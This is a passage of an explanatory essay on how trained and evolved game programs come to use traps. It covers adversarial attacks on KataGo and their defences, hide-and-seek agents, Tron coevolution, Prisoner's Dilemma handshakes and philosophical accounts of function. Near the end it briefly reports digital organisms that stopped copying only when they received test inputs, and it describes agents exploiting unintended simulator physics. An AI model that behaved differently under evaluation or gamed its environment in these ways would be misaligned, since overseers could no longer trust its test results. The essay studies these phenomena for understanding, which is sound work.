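The search cannot account for the entire strategy. In one game, a Go expert on the team copied the attack by hand and had the inner group in place by move 36, but KataGo did not resign until move 210. A search of 600 visits does not reach that far, and giving the attacker more visits brought no improvement. The early moves must owe a good deal to the attacker's network, which had learned from earlier games what kinds of positions led to wins. The attacker used a model of its opponent to plan over short stretches, but it learned the overall scheme of building rings in training, without any designer telling it to.

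People can also carry out the same scheme deliberately. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server, and could win even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The expert had learned the method from the attacker's recorded games and did not need a copy of KataGo's network. The attacker could also win some games without an exact copy of its opponent's network. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs, while its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. These rates are low, but a player of its strength would normally win none.

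### Defences against the ring

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, started from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games against the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of its games against a network from May 2023 at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. The first was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Under Wu's explanation, a different design might not have the weakness, so Tseng and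 colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it played at about the level of the best humans.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
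| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, but they made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the attacker in the first row won 27% at 65,536 visits. A different attacker achieved the 56% in the third row, so that figure does not mean that KataGo had become weaker by May 2024.

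In each round of the arms race, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time with a moderate amount of search. These defenses carried over poorly to the next variation of the ring, though people find the variations about equally easy to handle. The transformer failed too, so convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never have reason to build such a ring or attack one.

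The gift attack relies on a different mistake. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently evaluating the position as if it could capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. As a result, an attacking group that had seemed dead survives. The network may have learned to ignore the rule in such positions because similar shapes are harmless in most games. The mistake becomes apparent within two or three moves, so more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the mistake involving the ring.

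One of the later attackers shows how much of a trap a network can learn. This attacker, which was trained separately, still won 13% of its games with its own search switched off. Without search, it neither looked ahead nor consulted KataGo's network, although it had done both during training.

The May 2024 network appears to be the most recent one with a published test of this kind, so it is unknown whether the attack still works against KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026. Wang and colleagues suggest that other training methods may resist exploitation better than self-play, such as training against a varied population of opponents or counterfactual regret minimisation. The latter has produced programs that beat professional poker players, but it is hard to apply to games with very many positions.

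### Hide-and-seek

KataGo's attackers trained against an opponent that did not learn, but in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), both sides learned at once. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, had teams of one to three simulated hiders play against teams of one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Players could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

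Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40% of the game, the seekers could not move and neither team received points. After that, the hiders received 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other change to the score was a penalty for leaving the arena, so players received no points for touching a box or a ramp.

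| Stage | New behaviour | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | At the start |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together, or against walls, and lock them as a shelter | After about 25 million games |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and climb in | About 75 million games later |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building | About 10 million games later |
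| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | After about 380 million games in all |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Each behaviour helped only because of what the other side had begun to do. Locking the ramps wastes time if no seeker uses them, and riding a box is pointless unless the hiders have built a shelter and put the ramps out of reach. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Seekers could ride a box because players could push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground, and a box moved with the player gripping it from on top. Like the tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents, the seekers exploited something the designers had not intended.

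None of these behaviours is strictly a trap, since locking a ramp does not lure the seekers into a wrong move. But they raise the same question about foresight, because a hider that locks a ramp while the seekers are still frozen prevents them from using it many steps later. During training, a second network estimated future rewards, and these estimates let credit for a good result pass back to earlier actions, much as in the tic-tac-toe example. A hider could therefore learn to lock ramps without working out, in any particular game, what a seeker would do with them.

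The design does not rule out that the hiders made such a prediction. The players had memory and could observe the positions and speeds of other players in view, so the argument that ruled out planning in Tron does not apply. Baker and colleagues write that agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs", but their main evidence is the behaviour itself and counts of how often players moved and locked objects.

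Baker and colleagues also tested what the players had learned by giving them five new tasks in the same simulated world. One was to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder, which should have been easy for players with a general idea of a shelter. The hide-and-seek players reached the same final score as players trained from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly. Their earlier practice did help on three of the other four tasks, including one that required putting boxes on marked sites. The researchers think the networks' skills were too closely tied to the original game for new training to reuse them easily, so a hider may still have had some notion of a shelter that worked only in hide-and-seek.

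## How the strategies depend on the opponents present

The hide-and-seek players learned skills closely tied to the game they had practised. Strategies are tied to opponents in the same way, because a trick wins games only if some opponent falls for it, and a program can make a mistake without losing games if no opponent punishes it. Researchers can measure this dependence by evolving similar programs against different opponents, or by testing finished programs against opponents they have never played.

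### Fixed experts and fellow learners

Angeline and Pollack (1993), in *Competitive Environments Evolve Better Solutions for Complex Tasks*, compared two ways of scoring evolving programs. An independent fitness function ignores the rest of the population. In tic-tac-toe, for example, it might score a program by its results against an unchanging expert player. A competitive fitness function depends on the other members of the population, which are also learning. Angeline and Pollack concluded that competition can provide more robust training.

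Reynolds, whose game of tag grew out of this work, describes the competition as a single-elimination tournament. The programs of each new generation play in pairs, the winners go on to the next round, and a program's fitness is the number of matches it wins before its first defeat. A tournament of 1,024 programs takes 1,023 matches, while pairing every program with every other would take 523,776. With so few matches, the scores are rough, because half of the programs play only once and a good program that loses to a better one in the first round scores nothing.

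Selection should favour different programs depending on whether the opponent is a perfect expert, a flawed expert or a fellow learner. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, and random programs lose to it nearly every time, so at first there is almost no difference in results for selection to act on. No trap can succeed either, because a perfect player never makes the mistake that a trap depends on.

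A program that has learned very little may be able to beat a flawed expert. Suppose the expert always prefers a corner to an edge, and always blocks at 4 when it faces threats at both 4 and 8. A program that always plays squares 1, 9, 7 and 8 in that order will win every game without any rule for blocking. Against an opponent that answers 9 with 2 instead of 3, the same program loses because it plays 7 when it should block at 8.

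In a tournament, this program would soon meet opponents that reply on different squares. Half of the programs also win their first match however badly everyone plays, so selection can favor some programs over others from the start. Reynolds adds that a tournament has no fixed expert for the programs to fit too closely. They can still become too closely fitted to each other.

### Tron players that left each other alone

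Before the Tron website opened, Funes and colleagues tried to evolve players without human opponents. They used a genetic algorithm to set the weights of a simple neural network. Such networks could play interestingly against people, but good weights were hard to find. Most runs ended in "live and let live", in which each player wound itself into the tightest spiral it could and so stayed as far from its opponent as possible.

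The researchers describe this as collusion, a stable pattern in which competing programs spare each other and stop improving, without any agreement between them. A population can stay in this pattern even though any competent attacker would break it. As an invented example, suppose that two spiralling players each win half of their games, and that a player that switched to a skilful attack would win 80%. If a skilful attack takes three separate mutations, and a player with only one or two of them attacks clumsily and wins 30%, selection will remove each mutation before the others arrive. Because no player is attacked, selection doesn't preserve the ability to defend either.

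*Hill Climbing* describes another attempt to learn Tron without human opponents. The method started with a blank player, held a tournament among slightly altered copies of it, and used the winner as the parent of the next generation. It failed because a player that beats similar players may still do badly against a very different strategy. Good Tron strategies can differ greatly, and small improvements over a parent lead towards only one of them.

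Programs that train without human opponents don't always end up this way. The networks that learned to box in an agent from the website had also evolved by defeating slightly altered copies of themselves. In backgammon, this kind of learning "worked rather well", according to Pollack and Blair. They attribute this to the game's unusual dynamics, which kept the learner from settling into a mediocre pattern that went unchallenged in its own games. Dice may help, because the same two players will seldom repeat a game.

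On the website, Funes and colleagues tried to keep the training opponents varied. The 10 training partners drawn from the background population were replaced in each generation, one at a time, and a candidate $r$ was scored by

$$F(r)=\sum_{r'\in T}\frac{\text{points}(r,r')}{1+\sum_{r''\in T'}\text{points}(r'',r')}$$

Here $T$ is the old training set and $T'$ contains the new members chosen so far. A win is worth 1 point and a tie 0.5. The denominator reduces the credit for beating an opponent that a chosen member already beats.

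Suppose one candidate beats opponents 1 to 4, a second beats 1 to 3, and a third beats 5 and 6. The computer first chooses the candidate with four wins. The second candidate now gets only half a point for each win, or 1.5 points, while the third still gets 2. The computer therefore chooses the third candidate next, even though it has fewer wins than the second, because it beats opponents that the first choice doesn't.

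### Beating agents and beating people

Every agent that played on the website had first placed near the top of a long competition among agents. Funes reports in *Distribution of Players* that their estimated strengths against human visitors still ranged from very bad to very good, so success against other agents did not guarantee success against people. He calls this difference between playing agents and playing people a "reality gap".

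Some of the spread must be noise, because Funes included agents that had played only a few games, and a few lucky or unlucky games can make an average agent look very good or very bad. The gap remained even though the newcomers had practised against agents that did well on the website. Some agents were strong against people, so training among agents was useful but unreliable.

The results against people also had to be interpreted carefully. In *From the Red Queen Effect to Statistical Fitness*, Funes explains that the original fitness formula came to protect agents that had been on the site for a long time. An agent's score was a sum over every person it had met, so meeting more people could raise it more than playing better. Suppose an experienced agent has met 300 people and does 0.05 better than average against each. Ignoring the formula's adjustment for people with few games, it scores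 15. A newcomer that has won every game against 10 people, each of whom usually loses half the time, scores only 5.

Such a newcomer could be discarded without having lost a game, while the slightly better-than-average agent stayed for many generations. An agent's long survival on the site is therefore poor evidence that its tricks kept working.

### A handshake among copies

The spiralling Tron players treated every opponent alike. Programs can also evolve to cooperate with their own copies and defect against everyone else, as Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found in strategies they had trained for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of these strategies evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other.

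In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but when the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defection in later rounds.

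This invented example shows how a handshake works. Each match lasts 100 rounds. The handshake program cooperates for three rounds and defects in the fourth. If its opponent has made the same four moves, it then cooperates for as long as the opponent does. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the match. Its rival is tit for tat, a well-known strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

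| Score of | Against a handshake program | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| A handshake program | 298 | 110 |
| Tit for tat | 105 | 300 |

When two handshake programs meet, each gets 9 points in the first three rounds, 1 in the fourth, and 288 in the remaining 96. Each finishes with only 2 points fewer than if both had cooperated throughout. Against tit for tat, the handshake program again gets 9 points in the first three rounds, then 5 for defecting in the fourth. But both players defect in the remaining 96 rounds and get 1 point each time, so the handshake program finishes with 110.

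Let $h$ be the share of handshake programs in a large population whose members meet at random. The average scores are

$$\text{handshake: } 298h + 110(1-h), \qquad \text{tit for tat: } 105h + 300(1-h)$$

The handshake program does better only if $383h > 190$, or $h$ is above about 0.496. When nearly everyone plays tit for tat, a handshake program averages about 110 points and a tit-for-tat player about 300. When nearly everyone uses the handshake, a tit-for-tat player averages 105 points and a handshake program 298. The handshake can therefore keep outsiders out of a population that already uses it, but it can't spread from a single program into a large population of tit-for-tat players. It must first reach about half the population, which can happen by chance when the population is small.

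Similarly, among the strategies that Knight and colleagues studied, those with handshakes resisted invasion best, while the best invaders had been trained simply to earn high payoffs.

The sequence is arbitrary. Another run might produce a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the next three, and it would also score 298 against its copies. But if it played the first program, neither would recognise the other's signal, and each would finish with 107 points. A signal is therefore useful only when enough other programs use the same one.

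A program could also imitate the signal and then defect. The handshake program stops cooperating after the first betrayal, so the impostor gets only 110 points. The impostor would get 490 if the handshake program never checked its opponent again.

The handshake program's opening sequence persists because of its effect in matches between copies of the program, which involve no deception. Against tit for tat, the sequence can easily look like a trap, because the program cooperates for three rounds and then defects. Compared with continued cooperation, the defection gains the program 2 points in the fourth round but loses it 190 over the whole match.

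### Progress that goes round in a circle

Each generation can beat the one before without the latest being the best if the game is intransitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe a cycle with four strategies, two for each of two competing populations. The invented trap game has the same structure, with traps and sound play on one side and naive and careful opponents on the other. Each change of strategy improves results against the opponents present at the time, but after four changes both populations are back where they started. Simione and Nolfi report that cycles like this are the most common outcome in competitive coevolution. Sinervo and Lively also found such cycles in nature, in side-blotched lizards.

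Cycles depend on the population losing its defence against traps. Once traps have disappeared, an opponent that can recognise them does no better than one that cannot, so selection no longer maintains the ability. Mutations may destroy it, or it may be lost when a change to the same part of the program improves something else. When traps return, the population has to evolve the defence again.

You can't tell from the fitness scores whether this is happening. If the predators' catch rate stays the same for 1,000 generations, both sides may be improving equally, or neither may be improving. If the predators begin to catch more, they may have got better or the prey may have got worse. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

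### Three kinds of progress

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, use Thomas Miconi's distinction between three kinds of progress to separate real progress from apparent progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress against all possible opponents.

Nobody can test a program against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress from samples. In a master tournament, they save players from many points in a run and match each with opponents saved from earlier and later points. A population that keeps returning to earlier strategies may beat its current opponents but lose to some it used to beat. For a broader test, researchers use opponents from separate runs, which the players cannot have met while evolving.

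Nolfi and Pagliuca made these measurements on simulated predator and prey robots, each 17 cm across, in a square arena with three-metre sides. The predator had 1,000 time steps, or 100 seconds, to touch the prey. The prey's score was the fraction of this time it survived, and the predator's score was the remainder. To keep the contest balanced, the prey's wheels could turn at up to 10 radians per second and the predator's at up to 8.5. Unlike the Tron agents, the robots had neural networks with memory.

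The researchers compared four methods, each intended to prevent cycling by controlling whom a robot practised against:

- The Archive method saved the best robot of every generation and chose 10 opponents at random from all those saved.
- Maxsolve\* did the same but limited the archive to 25,000 robots. Once it was full, the computer discarded robots that never did better than some other archived robot against opponents from any stage of the run.
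- Archive\* evolved 10 separate populations that contributed to one archive, which made the saved opponents more varied.
- The Generalist method used no archive. It kept 80 predators and 80 prey, and tested changes on more opponents than the robots had practised against.

Simione and Nolfi's Generalist method works in cycles of 20 generations. To improve the predators, for example, the computer picks 10 predators at random, then selects the 10 prey that do best against them. Copies of the predators evolve against these 10 prey. At the end of the cycle, the computer tests the copies against all 80 prey, and a copy replaces one of the worst predators only if it performs better than that predator. A change that helps against the 10 practice opponents but makes a predator worse overall is therefore likely to be discarded. Machine-learning researchers use a similar check when they test a model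 on data it wasn't trained on.

Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method 10 separate times, for 75 billion time steps per run. They selected the best predator and the best prey from each run, then matched each of the 40 predators against each of the 40 prey.

| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
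| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist robots did significantly better than the others, both as predators and as prey. Archive\* also did significantly better than Archive, but the difference between Archive and Maxsolve\* could have been due to chance. Results varied greatly between pairings, with standard deviations around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods.

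All four methods made progress over the whole run, but only the Generalist method improved the robots in every phase. Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into 10 phases and tested the final robots against opponents from all of them. If the robots had lost no abilities, they should do better the older their opponents are. The Generalist robots did so across all the phases. The Archive and Maxsolve\* robots did steadily better only going back four phases, so they had apparently lost some ability to deal with older strategies.

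The comparison does not establish why the Generalist method succeeded. It kept 80 parents on each side, while Archive and Maxsolve\* kept one and Archive\* kept 10, so some of its advantage may have come from a more varied population rather than from rejecting narrow improvements. The comparison also did not include ordinary coevolution, which takes no precautions against cycling, so the results show which of the four methods made the steadiest progress but not how much cycling each prevented.

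Saving old opponents does not always help. Simione and Nolfi cite a 1998 experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which robots trained against an archive of all the best past robots. The trained robots kept getting better against those opponents but ended up less effective than robots trained without the archive. An archive filled by a single line of descent may contain thousands of opponents with similar habits. Random opponents are more varied but never become stronger. In Othello, according to Simione and Nolfi, training against random opponents gave much poorer results than training against an archive of selected opponents.

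### A predator that spun on the spot

Even the broadly successful robots could be vulnerable to a particular opponent. Nolfi and Pagliuca describe a Generalist predator that was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly in place when one prey moved back and forth. Another prey circled counterclockwise around a predator, which kept making the same attack and missing.

Both prey seem to have found a trap, since their movements succeeded because the predators responded badly. But the prey that moved back and forth evolved in a different run from the predator that spun, so selection cannot have preserved the prey's movement for its effect on this predator. The movement may have had a similar effect on predators in the prey's own run, or it may have helped the prey dodge attacks and disabled this predator by accident.

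Testing the prey against predators saved from its own run, and not only against the predator that spun, could distinguish these explanations. If many predators from the period when the movement was becoming common also spun or failed to attack, the movement might have spread because of its effect on them. If they chased the prey normally, the spinning was probably a coincidence that arose from pairing a predator and prey that had evolved separately.

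### Replaying a claimed trap

The same test applies to any claim that evolution has produced a trap. A researcher saves the population at regular intervals, replaces the suspected trap with an ordinary move, and plays both versions against the same opponents from the same starting positions. For a set of opponents $S$, the average gain from the trap is

$$D(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{o\in S}\left[v_{\text{with}}(o)-v_{\text{without}}(o)\right]$$

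where $v_{\text{with}}(o)$ and $v_{\text{without}}(o)$ are the average results against opponent $o$ with the move and without it. The comparison matters because a strong program may win with its trap but win just as often when the trap is removed.

The researcher should measure $D$ against opponents from when the move was spreading, later opponents from the same run, and opponents from unrelated runs. In the trap game, the trap gains $1.6x-0.8$ points per game over sound play, where $x$ is the share of naive opponents. Suppose 70% of opponents were naive when the trap was spreading, 30% are naive later, and 45% are naive in an unrelated run. The trap then gains 0.32 points per game against the opponents it spread among, but loses 0.32 against the later ones and 0.08 against those from the unrelated run. Someone who tested the program only against later opponents would wrongly conclude that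 the trap had never been useful.

Different explanations for a striking move predict different results:

| Explanation | When the move was spreading | Later in the same run | Unrelated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap that opponents learned to avoid | Gain | Little gain, or a loss | Gain only if those opponents make the same mistake |
| A generally good move | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| A handshake | Gain if enough opponents share the signal | Gain while they still share it | Usually a loss |
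| A harmless side effect | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| An accidental weakness in one unrelated opponent | No difference | No difference | Gain against that opponent |

A cycling population complicates the second column, because the trap may stop working and later start working again. Testing against several saved generations is therefore more informative than testing against one. It also helps to test the move against opponents from long before it spread. If it works just as well against them, later opponents did not need a new weakness for it to succeed, and the move may have been missing only because no mutation had produced it.

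Testing an attacker against unrelated programs shows how widespread the mistake it exploits is. The attacker that trained against KataGo won a few percent of its games against two other strong Go programs, so they shared the weakness to some extent. But losing every game to them would not have disproved the trap, which only had to work against KataGo.

The full test is impossible when the opponents are people because, as Funes points out, researchers cannot recreate the behaviour of past players. He considered keeping some agents on the Tron website permanently as a fixed standard for measuring later visitors, but most people would have played them only a few times, and keeping weak agents would have slowed evolution. Researchers could still test the agent that boxed in a visitor against other agents or new volunteers, with and without the moves that made the box, but this would not show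 how the visitors who kept its ancestors on the site would have responded.

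## How to tell whether a program represents the purpose of its move

Replaying games with and without a suspected trap can show that the move won because opponents answered it badly, but not whether the program represented their mistake, since a reactive rule and a plan can produce the same move and results. Philosophers and biologists have the same difficulty with animals, whose behaviour often looks more thoughtful than it probably is.

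### A reason that nobody had in mind

Some ground-nesting birds flap about as if they had a broken wing when a predator approaches. The predator follows what looks like an easy catch and leaves the chicks alone. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, spelled out the reasoning a bird would need to do this on purpose. It would have to believe that the predator was about to find the chicks, would prefer to eat an adult, would chase an adult only if it had a fair chance of catching it, and would take a limp wing as a sign of such a chance.

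Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. More probably, the bird just feels an urge to do the dance when a predator approaches. Yet the reasoning still explains the urge, since the dance evolved because it fooled predators. Dennett calls this a free-floating rationale.

The rationale also supports predictions. Eye spots on a moth's wings startle or mislead animals that hunt by sight, so Dennett would not expect to find them where the moths' predators are bats and not birds. Similarly, a Tron strategy that relies on people losing track of the screen's edges should not evolve among agents for which the screen has no edges.

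The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that when a chimpanzee behaves as we do, we should start by assuming that similar psychological processes produce the behaviour, because that is the simplest assumption. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, agrees that it is the simplest but advises against it. He would take the absence of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis, because living things so often do clever things without understanding them.

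Dennett also describes a "Skinnerian" creature, which tries things out and repeats whatever works, and a "Popperian" creature, which tests its options internally before it acts. Between them he places a creature whose options immediately attract or repel it. After one bad experience, a rat can learn to avoid a smell without needing any idea of what would go wrong. A game program whose network gives a position a low score may avoid that position in much the same way, without working out the moves that would lose.

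### The chess program that wanted its queen out

Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could rely on it and expect to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the program stated the goal of getting the queen out early.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that the program's text is the wrong place to look. What matters is what the program represents while it runs. He describes several ways in which a program could come to play like this:

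| How the program works | Why the queen comes out early | Does it represent the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| In certain positions, it creates the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece | Those positions arise early, when the queen is that piece | Yes, while it runs |
| It considers weaker pieces first, and moves on if no move is aggressive enough | Few early moves with weaker pieces are aggressive | No |
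| It uses poor tactics to fight for the centre | Good opponents respond in ways that leave only the queen to protect the knights | No |
| It executes the instruction "if it is early, bring out the queen" | The instruction applies | No |

In the third case, Cummins remarks, early deployment of the queen is really the opponent's goal. The fourth case is less obvious because the program contains the instruction, but Cummins distinguishes executing a rule from representing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled, but nobody would say that it knows a rule about stretching. The chess program likewise follows its instruction without being able to reason about it or check it against evidence, so it doesn't believe that the queen should come out early, though its programmer may well believe this.

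According to Cummins, a system has knowledge or a belief only if it contains a representation while it runs, uses that representation as a premise in its reasoning and can correct it in light of evidence. If we adapt these conditions to traps, a program represents the purpose of its trap if some internal state stands for the opponent's likely mistake and helps to choose the move. The reactive rule for playing square 9 in tic-tac-toe has no such state. Trappy minimax has one, but it cannot correct its assumptions about what tempts opponents, so it only partly meets Cummins's last condition.

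### Purpose as a matter of history

A move can have a purpose that the program doesn't represent, provided that purpose is a matter of how the move came to be there. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of a thing $X$ is $Z$ if two conditions hold:

1. $X$ is there because it does $Z$.
2. $Z$ is a result of $X$ being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect.

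Ruth Millikan made the first condition more exact. In her account, an item has the function $F$ if it is a copy of earlier items, the copied features helped those items do $F$, and the item exists because they did $F$. Function in this sense is a selected effect, so an evolved program's move has the function of trapping if the program inherited the move from earlier programs that were copied because the move led their opponents into mistakes.

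Suppose a mutation first makes a tic-tac-toe program play square 9, and the program beats several children with that move. The move has no function in that first program, because it wasn't copied from an earlier one. If the program's descendants exist because of those wins, the move's function in them is to trap opponents. That would still be its function even if all later opponents knew the trick and the move never worked again.

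The selected-effect account can explain the purpose even of a trap that no program has set before, which trappy minimax may produce, by using what Millikan calls derived functions. A new item can take its function from the device that produced it, if that device normally does its own job by producing such items. A trap that a search has just computed gets its purpose from the search procedure, which Gordon and Reda built to set traps. The account therefore covers both planned and unplanned traps, and does not by itself distinguish them.

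### Whether the rationale adds anything

*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) accepts most of what Dennett says about the broken-wing display but objects to the term "free-floating rationale", which Benzon thinks turns a description into a thing. In his view, the rationale is an idea in biologists' minds that corresponds to a pattern of interaction among adult birds, chicks and predators. *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (Benzon, 2015) more bluntly calls free-floating rationales redundant, because once a biologist has found the pattern, saying that it has a rationale does not improve any prediction.

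Benzon also suggests that such talk comes naturally because people may be reusing mental abilities that evolved for dealing with other people, much as someone can memorise a speech by imagining a walk through a building. This technique works even though the speech is not a building. In the same way, a biologist can usefully imagine a bird's schemes without concluding that the bird, or evolution, has any.

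Dennett responds by comparing rationales to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before any physicist existed to calculate one, and which nobody thinks of as ghostly. The comparison is fair, but it also supports part of Benzon's case, because a centre of gravity adds no force to those acting on the asteroid's parts. Similarly, a rationale would add no facts to a complete record of which games an evolved program won, which mistakes led to those wins, and which copies the computer then made, since the term is a convenient name for part of that record.

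The objection doesn't refute the selected-effect claim, because that claim is about the record itself. If the trap gained points when opponents blundered, and the computer copied the program because of those points, then trapping explains why later programs have the move. Benzon asks for this kind of explanation, one that covers the costs and benefits of each behaviour and uses some evolutionary game theory.

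### Whether selection can explain a trait at all

Dennett argues that human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, much as a computer's states get theirs from its programmer. Nanay (2006) disputes this argument in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, and two of the objections he discusses would also affect claims about evolved traps.

Elliott Sober holds that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal is born with a useful mutation and passes it to her daughter, while the mother's brother, who lacks it, dies young. The daughter has the trait because the mutation arose in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death made no difference to that, so selection doesn't seem to explain why she has the trait.

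Karen Neander replies that selection can explain traits when it is cumulative, with each round changing what the next round starts from. For example, suppose a trap needs two mutations, one of them useful by itself. Selection causes neither mutation, but it spreads the useful one through the population, which makes the combination far more likely. Nanay regards the dispute as unsettled, but notes that even if Sober is right about individuals, selection can still explain how common a trait is in a population. The claim that a trap spread because it caught opponents requires only this population-level explanation.

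Nanay's other objection is that the account may be circular. To say that my heart is for pumping because earlier hearts were selected for pumping, one first has to say what makes all of them hearts. If the answer is their function, the explanation assumes what it was meant to explain. Shape can't define them, because a fish's heart differs in shape from a mammal's and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent isn't enough either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related by descent but are different kinds of limb. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't avoid the circularity, because deciding how recent requires knowing when the limb began to be selected for a different function.

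Researchers can avoid this objection with evolved programs in a way they can't with hearts. They can identify a move by the position and the action, as in "X has 1, O has 5, and the program plays 9", without mentioning a purpose. The computer can also log which program was copied from which. The objection is harder to avoid for the box in Tron, since no two boxes are alike and researchers might be tempted to count only those that caught someone. They would need to define a box geometrically, for example as an enclosed area above a certain size with an opening below a certain width, and also count the boxes that caught nobody.

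### Two effects that always come together

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue more generally that if two features always occur together, natural selection cannot settle which one a creature was selected for. Both features have the same record of survival. A breeder who wanted only one of them could say which, but natural selection has no mind and therefore no intentions. A frog, for example, snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Survival alone does not seem to determine whether frogs were selected for catching flies or for snapping at dark specks.

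In the 1980s, Sober used a child's toy to distinguish the things a process selects from the property it selects them for. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because the holes would let through a small ball of any colour and stop a large green one.

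Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object to explanations that depend on what would have happened, since events that never took place cannot have influenced survival. But size, not colour, affected how far each ball actually fell, and imagining a small red ball is only a way of finding this out. In an evolved population, researchers can test such cases as well as imagine them.

The Lausanne robots are a good test. When a robot switched off its light at the food, its neighbours lost a clue to where the food was. From one population alone, it would be hard to tell whether the behaviour spread because of this effect on the neighbours or for some other reason, such as a quirk of the controller. The researchers therefore varied whether the neighbours' loss helped or harmed the robot. Unrelated robots selected as individuals gained from that loss and evolved to conceal the food, while identical robots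 selected by colony suffered from it and evolved useful signals. Nothing else differed, so the contrast must come from how the light affected other robots and whose success counted in selection.

A similar experiment could test whether edging in Tron spread because it confused people. The website could show half its visitors a scrolling board, with their own cycle always in the middle. Walls along the old border would take up the same space, but they would no longer lie where the picture wraps around. If edging spread equally among agents that played each group, confusion about the edges was not the reason it spread.

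Some questions would remain even then. Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying when they received certain inputs, which occurred only in his test. One could ask whether they had evolved to stop "when tested" or "when those inputs arrive". The inputs triggered the response, and it spread because the organisms that had it survived the test. Once we know both facts, the choice of description makes no difference to what the organisms did.

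Dennett accepts that such questions may have no answer. His example is a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where a local coin has the same size, weight and metal. Nothing inside the machine determines which of the two coins it is detecting. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that selection leaves some descriptions open, but we can still tell apart effects that contribute differently to a program's score, at least when we can rerun the games.

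### What the wiring can rule out

We can establish from a program's evolutionary history that a move is for trapping. Whether the program also represents this purpose depends on how it works, and the easiest way to check is to list what information it receives and what it can store.

Sometimes a program's inputs and structure are enough to settle the question, because a program cannot represent an opponent's likely mistake if it has no relevant information or nowhere to work it out. The Tron agents had no memory and could not tell an opponent's wall from their own. The programs that moved Inführ's ants received no enemy positions except during and after fights. In the Lausanne robots, ten inputs were connected directly to three outputs, with nothing in between to hold an intermediate conclusion.

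This check can rule out that a program represents the purpose of its move, but it can't confirm it. The hide-and-seek players had memory and could see their opponents, but they may have used both only for well-timed habits. A lack of memory alone doesn't rule out planning. A chess position contains nearly everything needed to choose a move, so a network that sees the whole board could examine several future moves in a single pass, with each layer building on the one before. Without memory, it just couldn't carry a plan from one turn to the next. The lack of memory mattered so much in Tron because the eight readings left out the opponent.

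### Changing the opponent's habits

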